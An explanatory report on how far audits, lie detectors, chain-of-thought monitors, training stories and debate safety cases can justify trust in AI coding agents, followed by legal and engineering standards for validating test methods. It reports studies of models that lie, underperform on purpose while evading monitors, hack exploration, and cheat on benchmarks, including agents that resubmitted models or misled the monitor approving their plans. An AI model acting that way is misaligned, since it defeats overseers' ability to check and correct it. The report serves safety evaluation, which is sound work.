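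Researchers could instead study deception that occurs naturally, for example when a coding agent cheats on a task. An agent's actions can contradict its words, which is better evidence than two contradictory sentences from a chatbot. If the bank's agent reports that it ran the tests and the logs show that it didn't, the report is certainly false. But behaviour in natural settings usually has many possible explanations, including confusion, and current models may not deceive strategically in those settings at all.

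The remaining option is to train detectors on simple cases and hope that they work on serious ones. Smith and colleagues argue that without examples of serious deception, nobody can test whether this has worked, and that a company would want such a test before it paused a product because of a detector's warning. They don't claim that the approach will fail.

Since then, in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute have tried to do the third workaround properly. They found limited evidence that the models in seven existing families of model organisms held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so they trained 13 new ones. Some of these, for example, believe the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. If the user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender,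 the model uses the feminine form. The better of the two base models acted on its hidden belief about gender in 78% of such unfamiliar tasks, which is good evidence that the belief is more than a stock phrase.

Even so, they point out that testing a lie detector is circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies they can detect some other way, while the bank would most like to catch the lies that nothing else can detect.

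### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

*Liars' Bench*, a 2025 dataset from Kretschmar and colleagues, uses the first workaround. It contains honest replies and lies from several open-weight models, and the lies vary in subject and in the model's reason for lying. Goyal, Cen and Ho say in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that existing detectors systematically failed on some kinds of lie, especially when the conversation alone wasn't enough to identify it. Cooney and colleagues report that two well-known types of detector performed close to chance in many of the settings.

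Goyal, Cen and Ho used the same dataset to study what an auditor gains from seeing inside a model. They trained probes for four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. In the training examples, a user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instructions.

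They measured success by AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Access to one hidden layer, the one closest to the output, added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Without any hidden layers, 3,000 training examples gave a score of 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 that 100 examples gave with one layer. Combining 3,000 examples with one layer gave 0.98. A vendor that is reluctant to reveal much could therefore give auditors most of the benefit by opening a single layer. But the benefit varied between models. With only the text of the reply, the probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. (The plots of these trade-offs show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which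 makes the scores look somewhat better than an auditor should expect.)

These results all apply to the kind of lies the probes were trained on. On other kinds, the average AUROC with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. If the scores of lies and of honest replies follow bell curves with the same spread, and the auditor accepts a 5% false-positive rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch about 95% of lies, and one with 0.67 would catch about 15%. When one in ten of the agent's answers is a lie, an answer that passes the first detector has a 0.6% chance of being a lie. For the second detector the chance is 9%, so the bank learns almost nothing from a pass, since the chance was 10% before the test.

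For probes with access to hidden layers, extra training examples slightly lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies but raised it on familiar ones. Goyal, Cen and Ho suggest that the probes were learning details specific to one kind of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. The bank's agent would have no such instruction if its habit of planting flaws came from training.

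The worst results, 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, came from multiple-choice questions where a user announces a harmful purpose and the model picks an answer it wouldn't normally give. A score near 0.5 can mean that a detector misses lies or that some answers labeled as lies aren't lies, and mislabeling may partly explain these results. Smith and colleagues looked at an earlier version of these questions and found that a Gemma model often chose a wrong answer and then told the user that it had done so deliberately, which is odd to call a lie. The dataset's creators have since revised the questions, but Cooney and colleagues also report doubtful labels in this part of the dataset.

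Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models for which this doubt is smaller, because there is better evidence of what the models believe. The researchers tested four detectors on these models and on models that had only been told to lie. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would again score 0.5.

| Detector | Instructed to lie | Trained to lie |
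|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier that uses the model's replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| AI judge that reads the chain of thought | not compared here | 0.82 |

The judge did well partly because the researchers had discarded any response from these models in which the chain of thought showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. The judge was therefore reading the same evidence that the researchers had used to verify the lies. Smith and colleagues had predicted this weakness in labels of this kind.

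The first probe still tended to give the trained liars' lies higher scores than their honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. But the researchers had set its threshold for calling something a lie using ordinary conversations, and that threshold was wrong for these models. An auditor could adjust the threshold using known lies from the same model, but auditors of commercial agents don't have these.

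Thresholds can also be wrong because of simple mistakes. An earlier study reported that a similar probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. A bank that relied on the published number would have thought the probe missed at most 4% of lies, when it missed about 27%.

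### When the next model reveals less

A probe is fitted to one model, and the next version will have different activations, so researchers have to retrain the probe and find new labelled examples to test it on. Cooney and colleagues trained separate probes for every model. Their results are somewhat encouraging, because across 31 models all four detectors tended to do better on more capable ones. However, those models had been told to lie, and nobody has shown the same trend for models that learned to lie in training.

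Tools that read the chain of thought don't need retraining, but they depend on what the model writes there. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone who reads its reasoning is less able to tell what it is doing. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors catching it, and it could sometimes evade them on sabotage tasks.

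OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade the monitors. It found no sign that the model encoded hidden reasoning in ordinary text, and its other evaluations suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The improvement may well be real, but if those flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, as OpenAI's internal monitoring does, part of the drop could be due to the monitors missing more misbehaviour.

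So a monitor with good error rates on Sol may have worse ones on Astra, even if nobody changes the monitor. If models write down less of what matters, probes will also become more necessary but harder to validate, because researchers use the chain of thought to label the examples on which they test probes. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

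Changes in how companies build models could have a larger effect. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so lets a model do more reasoning without writing it out. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed that other companies might copy and extend the technique until people couldn't read a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily alarmed by Astra itself.

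### High assurance or one more signal

The 2024 paper *Safety Cases* rated arguments from interpretability as potentially strong but weak to moderate in practice, and said a moderately strong one might be achievable in the near term. A year later, Google DeepMind's research plan said interpretability seemed "very far from achieving the level of confidence required" to be a major basis for a decision to deploy a model. To serve that purpose, a tool would have to support a statement like "there is at least a 95% chance that this model doesn't believe it has a goal of sabotage". Cooney and colleagues call this the strong hope for lie detectors, and conclude that it is well out of reach. Their results and those of Goyal, Cen and Ho support DeepMind's judgement, at least for lie detectors, because a tool whose accuracy falls to near chance on new kinds of lies can't rule out a lie of unknown kind.

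Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope" that a detector can be useful as one tool among many, even if it only picks up something that tends to accompany lying. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also says that unreliable tools can add value, particularly for finding out why a model misbehaved or where to look for faults. If a probe reacts strangely to one of the agent's files, the auditors have a reason to read that file and can confirm any flaw without trusting the probe. When the probe flags nothing, they have nothing comparable to check.

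A weak detector could improve on the bank's audit if the two make unrelated errors. In the earlier example, 875 of 1,000 agents pass the audit, and 20 of those 875 have the habit of planting flaws. Suppose that a detector flags 35% of agents with the habit and 5% of those without, which is a balanced accuracy of 0.65. If its errors are unrelated to the audit's, it catches 7 of the 20 and wrongly flags about 43 sound agents. The chance that a passing agent has the habit drops from 2.3% with the audit alone to 1.6% with both tests. This is worth having if investigating the 50 flagged agents takes little work. But if the agents that fool the audit also fool the detector, it catches none of the 20.

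An audit of behaviour and a probe use different evidence, so there is some reason to expect their errors to differ. Results so far are mixed on whether they do in practice. Interpretability tools helped teams to win the 2025 auditing game, but in AuditBench the tools that used a model's internals did no better than the best tools that didn't.

The vendor can destroy this independence without meaning to. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) introduces a new detector, reports that a model can be trained to evade it, and recommends using it only alongside other checks. That evasion training was deliberate, but a vendor that uses a detector in training may cause the same problem by accident. DeepMind warns in its plan that training against interpretability tools makes them untrustworthy for assurance. Before relying on a clean reading, the bank should ask whether the vendor used the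 detector, or anything similar, to train the agent.

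## When safety research justifies trust in systems not yet built

Suppose the bank's vendor is still training version 5 of the agent and wants to promise customers now that the agent won't plant flaws in their code. The vendor could base this promise on its training method if research showed that the method reliably produces agents that don't plant flaws.

Such research would also help establish the missing base rate. If researchers could show that the vendor's method produces the habit in 1% of agents rather than 10%, an agent that passed the audit in the earlier example would have a 0.2% chance of having the habit instead of 2.3%.

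### Training stories

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed in *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* (2021) that people who train a model should set out what they expect to get and why. He calls this a training story. It consists of a *training goal*, which describes how the finished model should work inside, and a *training rationale*, which explains why training would produce a model that works that way.

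One of his examples is a network that learns to recognise cats in pictures. The goal is a network that uses roughly the same visual cues as a person, which would be safe because a set of cues doesn't plan anything. The rationale is that the network has to fit the labelled pictures, and human-like cues are a simple way to do so. There is evidence that image networks use rather different cues, so this story is at least partly false. Testing the finished network on more cat pictures might never reveal that, because it can label them correctly using other cues.

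Hubinger divides the goal and the rationale into two parts each. The four parts and some possible tests might look like this for the bank's agent.

| Part of the story | The vendor's claim | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent should work | It does what its instructions ask and has no other aim | Change the instructions slightly and check that its code and internal states change to match |
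| Why that would be safe | An agent with no other aim has no reason to plant a flaw | Look for situations in which such an agent would still plant one |
| What training requires | Only code that passes tests and review earns a reward | Submit flawed code and count how often it earns a reward |
| Why training favours this agent over others that meet the requirement | The model first learned from the work of mostly honest programmers, so honest work comes more easily to it than sabotage | Train many small models with and without that material, and compare how many become saboteurs |

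The claim in the second row is wrong. An agent that simply follows instructions would plant a flaw if an outsider hid instructions to do so in a file. The vendor can discover this before training anything by thinking about the goal.

The last row matters most. An agent that wants to do its job would meet the training requirement and pass an audit, but so would one that wants to plant flaws and waits until nobody is checking. The training story gives a reason to expect the honest agent, and researchers can test that reason by changing one part of the training at a time, which auditors can't do if they have only the finished agent.

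A training story doesn't make the audit unnecessary, though. Hubinger points out that an argument about what training tends to favour has to be right before training starts, because it includes no check on what training produces. He also wants people to work out what happens if an assumption is slightly wrong. If the vendor overestimates how careful its reviewers are, the agent may write some sloppy code, but if training favours the patient saboteur, the agent may pass every later test.

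A claim about a training method also needs evidence from many models. By the formula used earlier for testing tools, the vendor would have to train 59 models without producing a saboteur to bound the rate of saboteurs at 5%. It would also need a way to recognise a saboteur. No company will train 59 of its largest models for this, so researchers train small models and hope that what they learn applies to bigger ones.

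### From weaker models to stronger ones

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why that hope is risky. They examine a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on how to make their successors safe. Much of their argument also applies to research by people.

Researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on model organisms, and judge what the results mean for the model they care about. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that there is no clear way to mark the answer and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

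Other sciences have the same problem but usually recover from their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to give it up. The mistake did no great damage. If researchers wrongly conclude that a highly capable model is safe, they may discover the mistake only after a company has deployed it, and the consequences could be catastrophic. Bowkis and colleagues therefore argue that researchers must judge such a model correctly the first time.

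Most of the available evidence comes from models that are easier to catch than future ones may be. Today's models often write down what they intend to do or deceive people in obvious ways, and a method that works on them may fail on a model that does neither. It can also be unclear whether models become safer as they become more capable. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Changyi Li of Fudan University found that more capable models refuse obviously harmful requests more reliably. Li also found that they are better at finding loopholes when the harm is hidden in a realistic task, and that under pressure they sometimes do worse than weaker models.

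People who favour gradual deployment reasonably reply that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, research on the old one should nearly cover the new one, and mistakes should show up while they are still small. Some of this happened in 2026, when the break-ins during cybersecurity evaluations did limited damage and the companies learned things about their models and test environments that their planned tests had not shown.

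Gradual deployment works much better against some kinds of failure than others. An agent that guesses passwords to finish a task will do so while it is still weak, and someone will probably notice. But if an agent behaves well until it is powerful enough to get away with misbehaving, there are no early failures to learn from. Nobody knows yet which kind of failure more capable models will have.

Small steps can also add up to a large risk. If ten safety assessments each have an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%. If each generation of AI also helps assess the next, one early mistake could spoil all the later assessments.

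Studies can also share a blind spot, as audits can. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next model is scheming, and ten studies all suggest it isn't. A model that isn't scheming would pass every study, while a scheming model would have a 50% chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.01%. But suppose they share an assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that it is false, in which case a scheming model would pass all ten. The chance of scheming is then about 1.1%, a hundred times higher. Bowkis and colleagues worry about mistakenly treating such studies as independent, because each can be correct on its own terms while the overall conclusion is far too confident.

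### A safety case built on research premises

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where research provides most of the support for a verdict on a system. A hypothetical AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research and worries that the agent might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre.

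The company trains the agent through debate. Two AI debaters argue about an answer, a judge decides who won, and training rewards the debaters accordingly. The judge is a model that imitates human judgement. People may not be able to spot a superhuman agent's lies, but its opponent is about as capable and gains by exposing them. The company hopes this makes honesty the best strategy.

The safety case makes four main claims: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, good play leads to mostly correct answers, the error rate stays low in use, and a low error rate is safe enough in this setting. These claims rest on more specific premises.

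| Premise | Kind of support | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the game well | Theoretical: a proof | A proof that checking a claim can take vastly more computing power than making it |
| Ordinary training finds this way of playing | Theoretical and empirical: results for simpler games, and signs that further training brings little improvement | Training that settles on a worse strategy |
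| The agent doesn't avoid strategies that would earn a high reward | Empirical, but no reliable method exists | A winning argument that the agent could make but deliberately never tries |
| One debate gives nearly the same answer as exploring every possible argument | Theoretical: a proof | A false argument with a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time |
| Exploring every argument would usually lead to the truth | Theoretical for the form of the debate, empirical for the judges | A false claim that wins by using one word in two senses, or a bias that the judges share |
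| Small errors in the debaters' probabilities don't change the answer | None yet | Many relevant questions where a tiny error reverses the answer |
| Continued training keeps the error rate low in use | Empirical: checks that the retraining works | An error rate that rises between updates |
| Sabotage takes more errors than the agent can make in one run | Analysis of possible attacks, and a calculation | An attack that needs only one or two errors |

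A proof can cover models that don't exist yet, as long as its assumptions hold for them. But the proofs here don't address whether human judges share a bias, which only experiments can reveal. So far, experiments have found that debate helps judges when the debaters have information the judges lack. They have not found the same benefit when the debaters have little or no such advantage. Most of these experiments also used simple debates about the same set of reading-comprehension questions.

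The third premise is the largest gap. A model might avoid a good counterargument during training to keep people from learning about it or to keep training from reinforcing it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to rule out this behavior, which is called exploration hacking. By contrast, if the sixth premise fails, the debate returns no answer, which makes the system less useful but not unsafe.

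The safety case also puts the argument for repeated correction into mathematical form. Suppose one decision can cost at most ρ, the company retrains the agent after every *k* decisions, and the agent makes *T* decisions in total. If the judge always rewards the right thing, the total loss compared with an aligned agent is at most of the order of

ρk√T

The average loss per decision is then of the order of ρk/√T, so it halves when the agent makes four times as many decisions. If debate leaves an error in a share ε of cases, the total loss has a second term, ρεT, which adds ρε to the average and doesn't shrink with more retraining. The company can tolerate mistakes and learn from them when ρ is small, but if a single decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ is so large that the formula gives no useful guarantee. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to low-stakes settings, though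 they hope to extend it.

Even in a low-stakes setting, a low average error rate may not be enough to prevent sabotage. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, one action in 1,000 is bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors occur at random, the chance of ten in one run is about one in ten million. But an agent could behave perfectly in nine runs and make ten errors in the tenth, with the same average. Resetting the datacentre between runs wouldn't prevent this, because the agent could decide at random in each run whether to attempt sabotage. The company would have to catch the sabotage during the run or when it checks the finished paper, which must pass several further debates before anyone uses it.

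Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong safety argument of this kind with current techniques. The sketch is still useful because a critic can challenge a particular premise, and a researcher can see which missing result would help most. The vendor's promise about version 5 would be easier to judge if it came with a similar table.

### What makes a research result dependable

The bank can't prove theorems about debate or train dozens of models, so it has to decide how far to trust other people's research. One good sign is a correct prediction made in advance, because researchers who have already seen their results can often find some measure on which their method worked. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told the Seoul workshop that developers should state safety properties beforehand, then test them. Preregistration, as in Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, lets others check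 that the prediction came first.

Researchers could practise on past models by using only what people knew about one generation to predict how the next would fail, then checking the prediction against what happened. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, suggest training a model to make such forecasts. A good record over several generations would be evidence that conclusions carry over from weaker models to stronger ones. It would be weaker evidence about a generation that gains an important new ability, such as always recognising when it is being tested.

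Testing at several scales also helps, because a method that works equally well on models of five different sizes is more likely to work on a sixth than one tested on a single size. Results also depend on how much computing power a model uses during the test. At the Seoul workshop, Noam Brown of OpenAI described a cybersecurity test on which GPT-5.5 scored 82% and its predecessor 79%, but the older model had spent longer thinking, and the real difference was much larger. The newest models keep improving even after tens of millions of tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning, so a model that looks harmless in a test that limits its reasoning may be dangerous when allowed to think longer. Brown recommends testing with several amounts of computing power and extrapolating.

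Other researchers also have to be able to repeat the work. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that this is often impossible. NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference. They say that in most of machine learning, researchers share more when a claim matters more, but in AI safety the most important claims are often the hardest to reproduce, which they call an "evidential inversion". Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test, but a company that reports finding that its model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons may publish neither its test procedure nor its threshold for danger.

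Vishwarupe and colleagues draw their evidence from other people's work. They cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave AI developers an average score of 40 out of 100 and found that no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. They also discuss Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for it, and outside organisations published their own evaluations, but parts of the risk assessment were redacted and outsiders couldn't reproduce the safety claims.

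This shows that people can't check many important claims, but not how many of them are false. Vishwarupe and colleagues didn't try to replicate any. Reproducing a result also doesn't show that the test measures safety. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, it will probably do so again when someone else runs the same test. But publishing the test lets others notice the clue that the model used to recognise it.

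Some details would be dangerous to publish, such as questions that reveal how to build a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers publish everything they safely can and show the rest to a confidential panel. Researchers who can't do even that would have to make a weaker claim. For example, a hypothetical company could say that 90 days of monitoring suggested incidents weren't escalating, but it couldn't use this to argue that the model was safe to release.

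Companies might publish elsewhere, though Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that they value the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of their research papers, but much of what the bank would read about its agent is in system cards and risk reports, which companies publish without going through a conference. The confidential panel would also begin with at most five papers per conference. The bank can still apply the underlying rule by giving less weight to any claim that no independent person has been able to check.

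### Research done by AI

AI agents now do some of the safety research. In work at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known problems in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each method on one processor for about 30 minutes and shared the results.

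For each problem, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. For example, a method that raises a model's honest answers from 40% to 85% closes 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, which lowers the overall score when results are uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 43%, compared with 63% for an ordinary average. A method that makes no progress on even one benchmark scores zero.

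The agents made progress on all ten problems. In every case, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Tests with Petri, the automated audit tool, showed improvements in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is useful evidence about scale, but a model 4.7 times the size of one with two billion parameters is still small.

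Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. However, each researcher had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing results, while the agents could keep trying, so Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

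The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random measurement error of about three percentage points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. An error of that size can't explain the difference between 85% and 20%, but the researchers' lack of a second attempt might explain a good part of it. The remaining three problems had no human ideas for comparison.

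The check for side effects also has limits. It covers mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and disqualifies a method only for a clear decline. The version of the paper on Anthropic's website is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The other version's wording fits the evidence better. It drops "reliably", adds "well-characterized", and says that the methods "largely" preserve the models' general abilities.

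Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it made training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. None of the methods the paper reports as its best came from cheating. But the monitor that approved the agents' code and later confirmed suspected cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that another copy of the same model judged reasonable.

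In one experiment directly relevant to the argument for small steps, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it raised that version's alignment score to 65%, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This suggests that a weaker model can help to fix known faults in a stronger one. However, the score came from Petri audits of the same ten problems that Sonnet was trying to fix, so the result is only weak evidence about faults that nobody thought to measure. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

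*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on a less structured task. The research questions came from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers or found them online. The agents, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering and wrote papers. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result.

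The original authors knew the subject very well, though they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues collected predictions from twelve coauthors before the experiment and released the reviews and the records of the agents' work, so others can judge whether the rejections were fair. But after two rejections out of two, the 95% upper bound on the true acceptance rate is still 78%. Reviewers also reject many papers by people. The questions concerned AI research in general, not safety in particular.

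Both studies used the same model, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a score to improve and hundreds of attempts. Kirgis and colleagues let their agents decide what would count as a good answer, and experts judged the result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also report that agents outperformed people, on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. That problem also had a numerical score. The bank could therefore put some trust in AI-produced research that reduces a known, measurable fault, but it should be much more careful if an AI concludes from a body of research that version 5 will be safe.

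Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to think that mistakes in AI-produced research will be harder to find than human ones. Training rewards models for work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Models may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. And agents can produce far more research than people have time to read. Even when humans had done the work, the auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues flagged only about half of the sabotaged projects.

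*Alignment is not solved*, a more optimistic essay, suggests asking models to replicate their most interesting results many times. This would catch lucky results and some programming errors, but it would be less likely to catch a mistaken assumption that all copies of the model share.

Researchers can measure an AI's judgement by testing it on questions with known answers that it can't have seen. SecureBio AI, which tests models' knowledge of biology, gives them the set-up of a real but unpublished experiment and asks them to predict the result. Bowkis and colleagues propose something similar for alignment, using research projects that people finished after the model's training data ends. Researchers would give the model the notes and code from partway through a project and compare its conclusions with the project's final ones. They could also plant errors in a collection of papers and count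 how many the reviewers find. These tests would provide something like an error rate for AI researchers and their reviewers, but only on questions that people have already answered.

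## Rules for approving test methods and evaluators

The bank would like someone with more time and expertise to approve its auditors' methods in advance. Courts and engineers have relied on this kind of prior approval for decades, and several US states passed laws about AI evaluators in 2026.

### What a judge looks at

Two American families sued the drug company Merrell Dow over their children's serious birth defects, which they blamed on Bendectin, a medicine for morning sickness. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, none of which had found that the drug caused such defects. The families' eight experts thought it did, based on animal and test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of the published data. The lower courts refused to consider the experts' testimony because scientists did not generally accept their methods.

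In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court ruled that general acceptance was no longer the deciding test in federal courts. Judges must now decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear the result. They can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. The Court told judges to assess the method rather than the expert's conclusion. Otherwise a judge could decide the case in advance by admitting only the experts they agree with. The bank has a similar reason to choose an audit method before it knows whether the agent passed.

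Four years later, the Court accepted that methods and conclusions can't be fully separated. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, industrial chemicals he had handled at work. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed cancer after scientists injected them with PCBs. Animal studies are a respectable method, but the mice had a different cancer and had received far larger doses than he had. The Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data.

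AI audits can have the same gap. If an audit finds 80% of planted faults in a good study, it provides evidence about whether the bank's agent has a similar fault. Even with a sound method, an auditor who concludes from a clean result that the agent "is aligned" goes far beyond the data.

PCAST, the council of science advisers that distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied, was stricter than most judges. It would not call a forensic method valid in general without well-designed studies from more than one group. It was willing to accept a fairly high error rate if juries heard about it, so fingerprint comparison passed with two such studies, even though one of them could not rule out a false-positive rate as high as 1 in 18. Matching bullets to guns failed because it had only one well-designed study, although that study had found a false-positive rate of about 1 in 66.

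By this standard, AuditBench would count as one study of the tools it compares, and it doesn't measure false positives. But PCAST could only give advice. The US Justice Department rejected its recommendations, and many judges still let firearms examiners testify, sometimes with limits on how certain they may sound.

### How much evidence a software tool needs

Car and aircraft makers use so many software tools to write and check code that they can't study all of them closely. Their standards therefore require more evidence about a tool when an unnoticed error in it could do more harm.

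Suppose a team uses a program to search a car's braking software for errors. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, the team would classify the program in three steps:

1. Could a malfunction of the program put an error into the brakes, or let one through? It could, because the program might miss an error. If the answer were no, the team could use the program without further evidence.
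2. How likely is it that something else would catch the program's mistake? If separate tests would almost certainly reveal it, the program gets confidence level 1 and again needs no further evidence. If the team has only medium confidence in those tests, the program gets level 2. If there is no good second check, it gets level 3.
3. How dangerous would a failure of the brakes be? Suppose they belong to the strictest of four classes. At level 3, the standard then highly recommends validating the program or using one that its makers developed to a safety standard. A good record on earlier projects carries less weight than it would for a less dangerous part.

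If someone else has qualified the program, the team must still confirm that the qualification applies to its version and use. This requirement is close to PCAST's idea of "validity as applied."

The aviation standards DO-178C and DO-330 also distinguish between tools that check code and tools that write it, which is useful for the bank. A tool that only checks code can miss an error but can't create one, so it usually needs only the lowest of five qualification levels. It needs a higher level if the software is highly critical and engineers skip another check because the tool found no errors. A tool that writes the most critical code needs the highest level, unless somebody verifies everything it produces.

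By the same reasoning, the bank needs better evidence about its audit if it would stop reviewing the agent's code after a clean result. In the earlier example, an agent that habitually planted flaws had a 1.6% to 10% chance of getting a given flaw past both the audit and the engineers, depending on whether the two checks tend to fail together. Without the engineers' review, the chance is 20%.

The engineering rules don't fully apply to AI. Braking software doesn't detect that someone is checking it, and engineers can test a code checker on thousands of programs with known errors. The second step is also harder, because the bank would have to know whether its other safeguards catch the agents that the audit misses. Still, the bank can work out what it would stop doing after a clean result without knowing an error rate.

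### What the AI laws approve

The recent AI laws judge different things, and none of those in this table directly approves a test method.

| Law | What it judges | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | An evaluator | A state agency designates organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks |
| California AB 1405 | An evaluator | From 2029, auditors who check the controls that state law requires for AI must register |
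| Illinois SB 315 | A developer | From 2028, large developers need a yearly outside audit of compliance |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | A system | In a pilot scheme, up to five approved organisations assess AI systems against state standards |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A model | Developers must evaluate their most capable general-purpose models |

Under the original version of California's SB 813, private bodies would have certified AI models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified model had injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. A certificate based on tests with unknown error rates would therefore have made it harder for injured people to win in court.

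Governor Newsom signed a very different law in September 2026. Under its text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state designates "independent verification organizations". No company has to hire one, and the state must publish a notice that its criteria do not endorse any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

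Kalkar and colleagues say this designation requires "documented methods". The enacted text doesn't use that phrase, but it includes part of the idea. An applicant must list the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use, and a designated organisation must summarise its methodologies in a report every year. The law's minimum criteria cover the ability to assess risks, technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence, but none requires evidence that a method finds what it is supposed to find.

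The state agency could still add such a requirement, since it has until January 2028 to write the detailed criteria. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, says it requires evaluators to use "credible methodologies". The agency will determine whether that means measured error rates or just familiar methods.

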